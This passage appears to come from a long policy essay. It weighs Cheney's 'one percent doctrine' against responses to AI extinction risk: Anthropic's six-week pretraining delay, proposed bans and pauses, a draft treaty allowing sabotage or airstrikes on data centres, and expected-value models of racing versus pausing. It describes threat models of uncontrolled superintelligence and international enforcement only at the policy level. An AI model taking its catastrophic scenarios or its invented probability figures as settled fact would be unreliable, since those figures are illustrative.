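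The danger from Pakistan met the doctrine's threshold but did not get the full response. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and two of its retired nuclear scientists had talked to bin Laden about building one. Albright and Higgins report that in June 2002, while the administration was considering how to remove Saddam, American officials told *The Wall Street Journal* they were very worried about two other veterans of Pakistan's weapons programme. The officials already suspected one of these two of trying to sell weapon designs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Pakistan was the more obvious potential source of a bomb for terrorists.

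The United States had good reasons not to treat Pakistan as it treated Iraq. An invasion could have led to nuclear war, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. But the doctrine does not take the downsides of a response into account. Officials who accepted these reasons were weighing one danger against another, as expected value requires, and they could have weighed the dangers of invading Iraq in the same way.

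The doctrine doesn't rank threats above 1 percent, so anyone who adopts it has to choose among them on some other basis. Officials who applied it selectively may therefore have been sincere. The doctrine would justify a careful official's choice of the threats that are most likely or easiest to reduce, but it would equally justify another official's choice of an enemy he already wanted to remove.

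### No second attack

The doctrine's defenders can point out that al-Qaeda never repeated the September 11 attacks. In a speech in May 2009, Cheney defended the administration's counter-terrorism policies by saying America had gone seven and a half years without another such attack. That was an achievement if the policies were responsible for it. Many people had expected worse, and in June 2003 the American government warned of a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years.

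In his 2010 paper *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen considers why no such attack had happened. The American response may have destroyed much of the organization that carried out the September 11 attacks. Al-Qaeda may also have failed to get the weapons it wanted and been unwilling to settle for anything less. Its deputy leader Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", but no such attack followed. Some of the group's threats may have been empty. He thinks each explanation may be partly true, and only the first gives much credit to American policy.

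The absence of an attack is especially weak evidence for a rule about small chances, because an unlikely event usually doesn't happen anyway. Suppose the chance of a second attack on that scale was 1 percent a year, and the administration's policies halved it. Over eight years, the chance of no attack would be about 92 percent without the policies and 96 percent with them, so eight years without an attack would be little evidence that the policies worked.

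If the chance of another attack had been 20 percent a year, eight years without one would have been stronger evidence that the policies worked. The chance of going all eight years without an attack would have been about 17 percent without the policies and 43 percent with them. The defence is therefore most persuasive to people who thought another attack was likely, and they did not need a one percent doctrine to justify the policies.

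Even if the policies did prevent an attack, the effective ones may have been those that officials weighing expected value would also have chosen, such as tracking al-Qaeda's money and questioning its contacts. The invasion of Iraq can't have stopped Saddam Hussein from giving terrorists stockpiled weapons of mass destruction, because he had none.

### Which failures belong to the rule

Much of what went wrong in Iraq could have happened under any rule. Curveball's lies and the mistake about the aluminium tubes made the danger look far more likely than it was, which would also have misled an official who multiplied probability by harm. So would badly underestimating the cost of a war. If Lebovic is right that the administration wanted to remove Saddam from the start, the decision depended even less on how anyone reasoned about small chances.

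The doctrine does deserve blame for making new evidence matter so little. Suppose officials were 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and each round of inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they existed. After one fruitless round, the officials should have been about 73 percent sure, and after two, about 45 percent, which would be a strong reason to wait for a third. Under the doctrine, the policy would not change until the chance fell below 1 percent, which would take six fruitless rounds. Bush's refusal to give inspectors more time may have had other causes, but it is what we would expect from someone following the doctrine.

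The rule also wrongly leaves out the harm that a response can do. Officials could have known beforehand that a war would kill many people and might go badly. Lebovic asks how an administration that supposedly deliberated so carefully could pay so little attention to the consequences of going to war. An official who treats an attack as certain will find it easier to think that nothing she does to prevent it could be worse.

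These two faults, and the lack of any way to choose between threats, would be just as serious if someone applied the rule to another danger. The errors about Iraq's weapons and the administration's other aims would not carry over in the same way. A critic who cites Iraq against a strict AI policy would need separate evidence that the estimates of extinction are as poor as the intelligence on Iraq, or that the policy's supporters have other motives. Otherwise, the critic has to show that supporters would want the same policy regardless of the evidence and the harm it did.

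## What the response costs, and the dangers it brings

The invasion of Iraq harmed mostly people who had no say in it. Cheney's rule concerned threats from abroad, so a full response could mean preventive war, an attack on an enemy that might become dangerous later. Most proposals for strict AI policy ask a government to restrain companies at home, or a company to restrain itself. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, people will have lost money and perhaps some medicines, but voters can elect a Congress that repeals the law. A few proposals go much further, and the most drastic would let states bomb data centres in other countries.

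| Response | What it involves | Whom it restrains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits | Outsiders check models before companies use or sell them | Companies at home | False reassurance |
| Delay | A company or a law holds back one step for weeks or months | Companies at home | A smaller lead over rivals |
| Pause | Advanced development stops until it meets some condition | Companies in one or more countries | Rivals catch up, benefits come later |
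| Ban | Superintelligence stays illegal unless lawmakers change their minds | Companies in one or more countries | Benefits never come |
| Treaty enforced by force | States sabotage or bomb projects that break a ban | Other countries, including some that never signed | War |

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a pause with a ban. Someone who weighs the downsides of each response will accept those further down the table only if she thinks extinction is more likely, whereas a follower of the one percent doctrine could accept all five at a 1 percent chance.

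### Amodei's six weeks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has chosen responses near the top of the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well governments oversee them.

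He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is meant to keep people involved when AI helps build its successors, and safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He also wants mandatory testing, and regulators who can block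 a model if its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for the thresholds for blocking a model, and that he described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic postponed the training of one future model and, as Scripps News reported, paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Neither decision ends the company's development of AI, though some headlines made it sound that way. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) used the word "Halts" in its headline, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treated the two decisions as one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) has "Paused" in its title but quotes a passage in which Amodei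 says "delayed". In the essay that passage comes from, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though it is modest by any other standard. Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a company that loses six weeks makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though share prices rise for many reasons.

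Greg Casar replied that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and again asked for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei doesn't explain that last belief, and asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Someone who would refuse a pause even then must think the benefits of going ahead outweigh the danger.

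### Air strikes on data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known description of the other end of the scale in a March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thought they should fear a war between countries less than a violation of the ban, and should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent a violation. He was asking states to enforce an agreement, not private citizens to attack anyone. He also expected extinction if companies kept developing AI, so he wasn't arguing from a small chance.

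Four researchers at the institute Yudkowsky founded do argue from a lower probability. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They believe the danger is large, but write that "Even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough" to motivate global enforcement.

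America and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some existing models exceed, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone who owned a cluster of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades.

The treaty would restrict research too, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, below the level that needs any approval. A long halt therefore needs either much tighter limits on chips or some control over what scientists may study.

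Under the enforcement terms in the full version of the paper (2025), a member state may take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence or is about to, even in a country that never signed. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state can't use Protective Actions as a pretext for changing another country's government or taking its territory, and it must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

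These conditions are much stricter than anything in Cheney's remark. Credible evidence is a higher standard than a 1 percent chance, and the ban on regime change would have ruled out the invasion of Iraq as it happened. But the state that wants to attack also judges the evidence, and in 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed they had credible evidence about Iraq. The draft expresses the hope that states will wait for a ruling from the treaty's executive council, but acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

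Even fairly reliable intelligence could lead to many mistakes. Suppose that agencies examine 200 suspicious data centres, one of which hides an illegal project, and that their methods flag a real project 90 percent of the time and an innocent site 5 percent of the time. They would expect to flag about ten innocent sites, so the chance that any one flagged site is illegal would be only about 8 percent. Inspections would help, and the draft requires a member to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council agrees on a visit, but a country outside the treaty could refuse.

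The chance of extinction matters especially when the response is a military attack. Suppose a rival's data centre may produce an AI that kills all eight billion people, and bombing it would halve the danger but carry a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion. The expected loss from the war is 100 million lives. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the attack saves 400 million lives in expectation. If it is 1 percent, the attack saves 40 million and isn't worth the risk. The expected gains and losses are equal at 2.5 percent. An official who treated a 1 percent chance as certain would calculate that the attack saves four billion lives and would order it, even if she treated the nuclear war as certain too.

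An attack can also fail to reduce the danger. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. A government that loses a data centre to an air strike might likewise build the next one underground.

### The price of waiting

Even a peaceful ban would have a price, and the economist Charles Jones offers one way to estimate it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which is separate from his work on safety spending, he asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses a number of years, T, after which it stops using AI. It picks the T that makes this product largest:

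e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first part is the chance that humanity survives T years, and the second is how good life is for the survivors. The second part starts at 6 because people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, and it rises by the same amount each time income doubles. The product of the two parts is 6 if society never uses AI, and it peaks at about 6.7 if society uses AI for 40 years. Survivors would then be 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction over those 40 years would be one in three.

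That is a startling amount of risk, and it depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich. The result changes completely if income loses its value faster:

| Value of extra income | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40 | 55 times as high | 33 percent |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4 percent |
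| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times as high | 2 percent |

For people in the second row, the value of life starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich they become. Even if AI could make them infinitely rich overnight, they would refuse it if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 7. So people who agree that the chance is 20 percent could still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because some care more about wealth.

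Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made longer lives the centre of his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Someone who wants to maximize her expected years of life should then accept a chance of extinction p as long as

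(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent.

This number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable chance would be about 33 percent. The calculation also counts only people alive now. Anyone who thinks it matters that humanity has a future will accept far less risk, and so will anyone who thinks everyone dying at once is worse than the same people dying one by one.

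It also compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and most responses in the table are less drastic than giving it up forever. If superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would deprive 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, of long lives. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold would be less than a tenth of a point. Real benefits would arrive more slowly, so waiting would do even less harm. Bostrom himself finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, although he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

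### Who would hold the power

Governments can't enforce a long halt without new powers. Scher and colleagues concede that others could abuse their treaty, because it would gather AI chips in known places, monitor their use and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

That reply assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, whereas the main argument for the treaty is that nobody yet knows how. Someone who is unsure can reasonably worry about both dangers, but should give each its own probability. The treaty's monitoring would begin immediately, while control by a handful of people would require developers to learn how to control a superintelligence, which the treaty's drafters think they will probably fail to do.

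Milder laws raise a smaller version of the same problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's essay covers aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks regulating frontier companies would let the leading ones write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei's answer to companies that can't be trusted is outside testing, and outside checks would work for officials too if courts and legislators could review what they do.

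Emergency powers can last for decades. President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and presidents renewed it every year for more than twenty years. Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks, and later administrations used that authority against the Islamic State, a group that did not exist in 2001. A president who agreed with Sanders that AI is a national emergency could claim many powers. Legislators could limit them by writing an end date into the law, but the renewals suggest that this works only if extending the powers requires a vote in Congress and not just the president's signature.

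### When both choices could end in disaster

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first can be turned into a small-chance argument for racing:

1. If America stops, there is at least a 1 percent chance that a hostile government builds superintelligence first.
2. That government could use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps forever.
3. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance must be treated as certain.
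4. Therefore America must build superintelligence as fast as it can.

The argument for stopping has the same form, but with an AI that kills everyone if America continues in place of the hostile government. A follower of the one percent doctrine who accepts both probabilities must act as if continuing will certainly cause extinction and stopping will certainly cause domination, so she has to both stop and race. She could decide that extinction is worse and stop, but then she is comparing the size of the disasters, which isn't part of the doctrine, while still ignoring how likely each one is.

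Maximin may not settle the matter either, because stopping and continuing could have the same worst outcome. If America stops and a rival builds superintelligence carelessly, that could also end in extinction.

Weighing the risks does give an answer. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 100 and domination by a hostile government as a loss of 20. The probabilities here are invented:

| Choice | Chance of extinction | Chance of domination | Expected loss |
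|---|---|---|---|
| America races | 10 percent | 2 percent | 10.4 |
| America pauses alone | 9 percent | 15 percent | 12 |
| America and China both pause | 3 percent | 4 percent | 3.8 |

Every choice in the table carries more than a 1 percent chance of each disaster, so none is acceptable under the doctrine. By expected loss, pausing alone is slightly worse than racing, and pausing together is far better than either. Someone who accepted these figures would work toward an agreement with China. But if pausing alone carried only a 5 percent chance of domination, its expected loss would be 10, slightly lower than that of racing.

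People who study the race disagree about that chance. Scher and colleagues think that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and may steal them. Both could be right, because a Chinese company could catch up with a paused leader in six months and then find it much harder to move ahead with nobody to copy. Even a Chinese company that caught up would not necessarily dominate the world.

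There is more evidence about domestic rivals. Freedom Bunker reported that Google had released four frontier models in the weeks before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's leaders echoed his concerns on the same day and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but as a rule for everyone rather than a step their company would take alone. A law would bind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

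The doctrine can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. A Chinese official who follows it will treat a small chance that America is racing as a certainty, and will push China to race. American officials will then see a much larger chance that China is racing, and will have a better reason to race too. Both countries could end up racing even though each government would have preferred to wait.

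### Whether a pause would end

Advocates of a pause have a good reply to the argument for racing. People can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse an extinction. When people don't know which policy is the mistake, it makes sense to choose the one they can reverse, as long as they expect to learn something while they wait.

Some pauses do end. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Their worry was specific, and they could design laboratories and weakened bacteria to deal with it.

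Other pauses have lasted much longer than their wording suggested. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling. The pause began a few years later, and the commission planned to reassess it by 1990 but never lifted it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently, and decades later it still hadn't approved one. These pauses weren't necessarily mistakes, and many people are glad that the whaling pause continued. But anyone who supported them because they were meant to be temporary misjudged how long they would last.

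A pause on AI could easily drag on, as California's nuclear law has. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Researchers would have to build that record on systems small enough for the treaty to allow, and sceptics could always say, perhaps rightly, that a larger system might behave differently. The drafters openly say that governments should prepare for a long halt, and they advise leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

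The chance that a pause never ends can matter more than its planned length. On Bostrom's generous assumptions, about 7.5 percent of today's population would lose their long lives in a ten-year pause, while a permanent pause would lose people about 97 percent of the years they could have had. If there is a 20 percent chance that a ten-year pause becomes permanent, the expected loss rises from 7.5 percent to about 25 percent. The pause would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 25 percentage points, instead of 7.5, to be worthwhile. Someone who expects much less from superintelligence would see a permanent pause as a much smaller loss, but she should still account for the chance of one.

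When an advocate calls a pause reversible, a good test is to ask what would end it. Anthropic's delay has an end date in January, though Amodei may move it. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days ends by itself unless an agency extends it. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a scientific consensus but gave no way to measure it. The Sanders and Casar ban would last until Congress repealed it.

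Some harms from a pause would be permanent. People who die waiting for a cure don't come back, and a country that loses a decisive lead may never regain it. These losses are smaller than extinction, so they weaken but don't defeat the argument that waiting is safer because a pause can be reversed and extinction can't. That argument doesn't support military enforcement at all, because governments can lift a ban on training runs when they learn that the danger was small, but they can't undo an air strike or the war that follows it.
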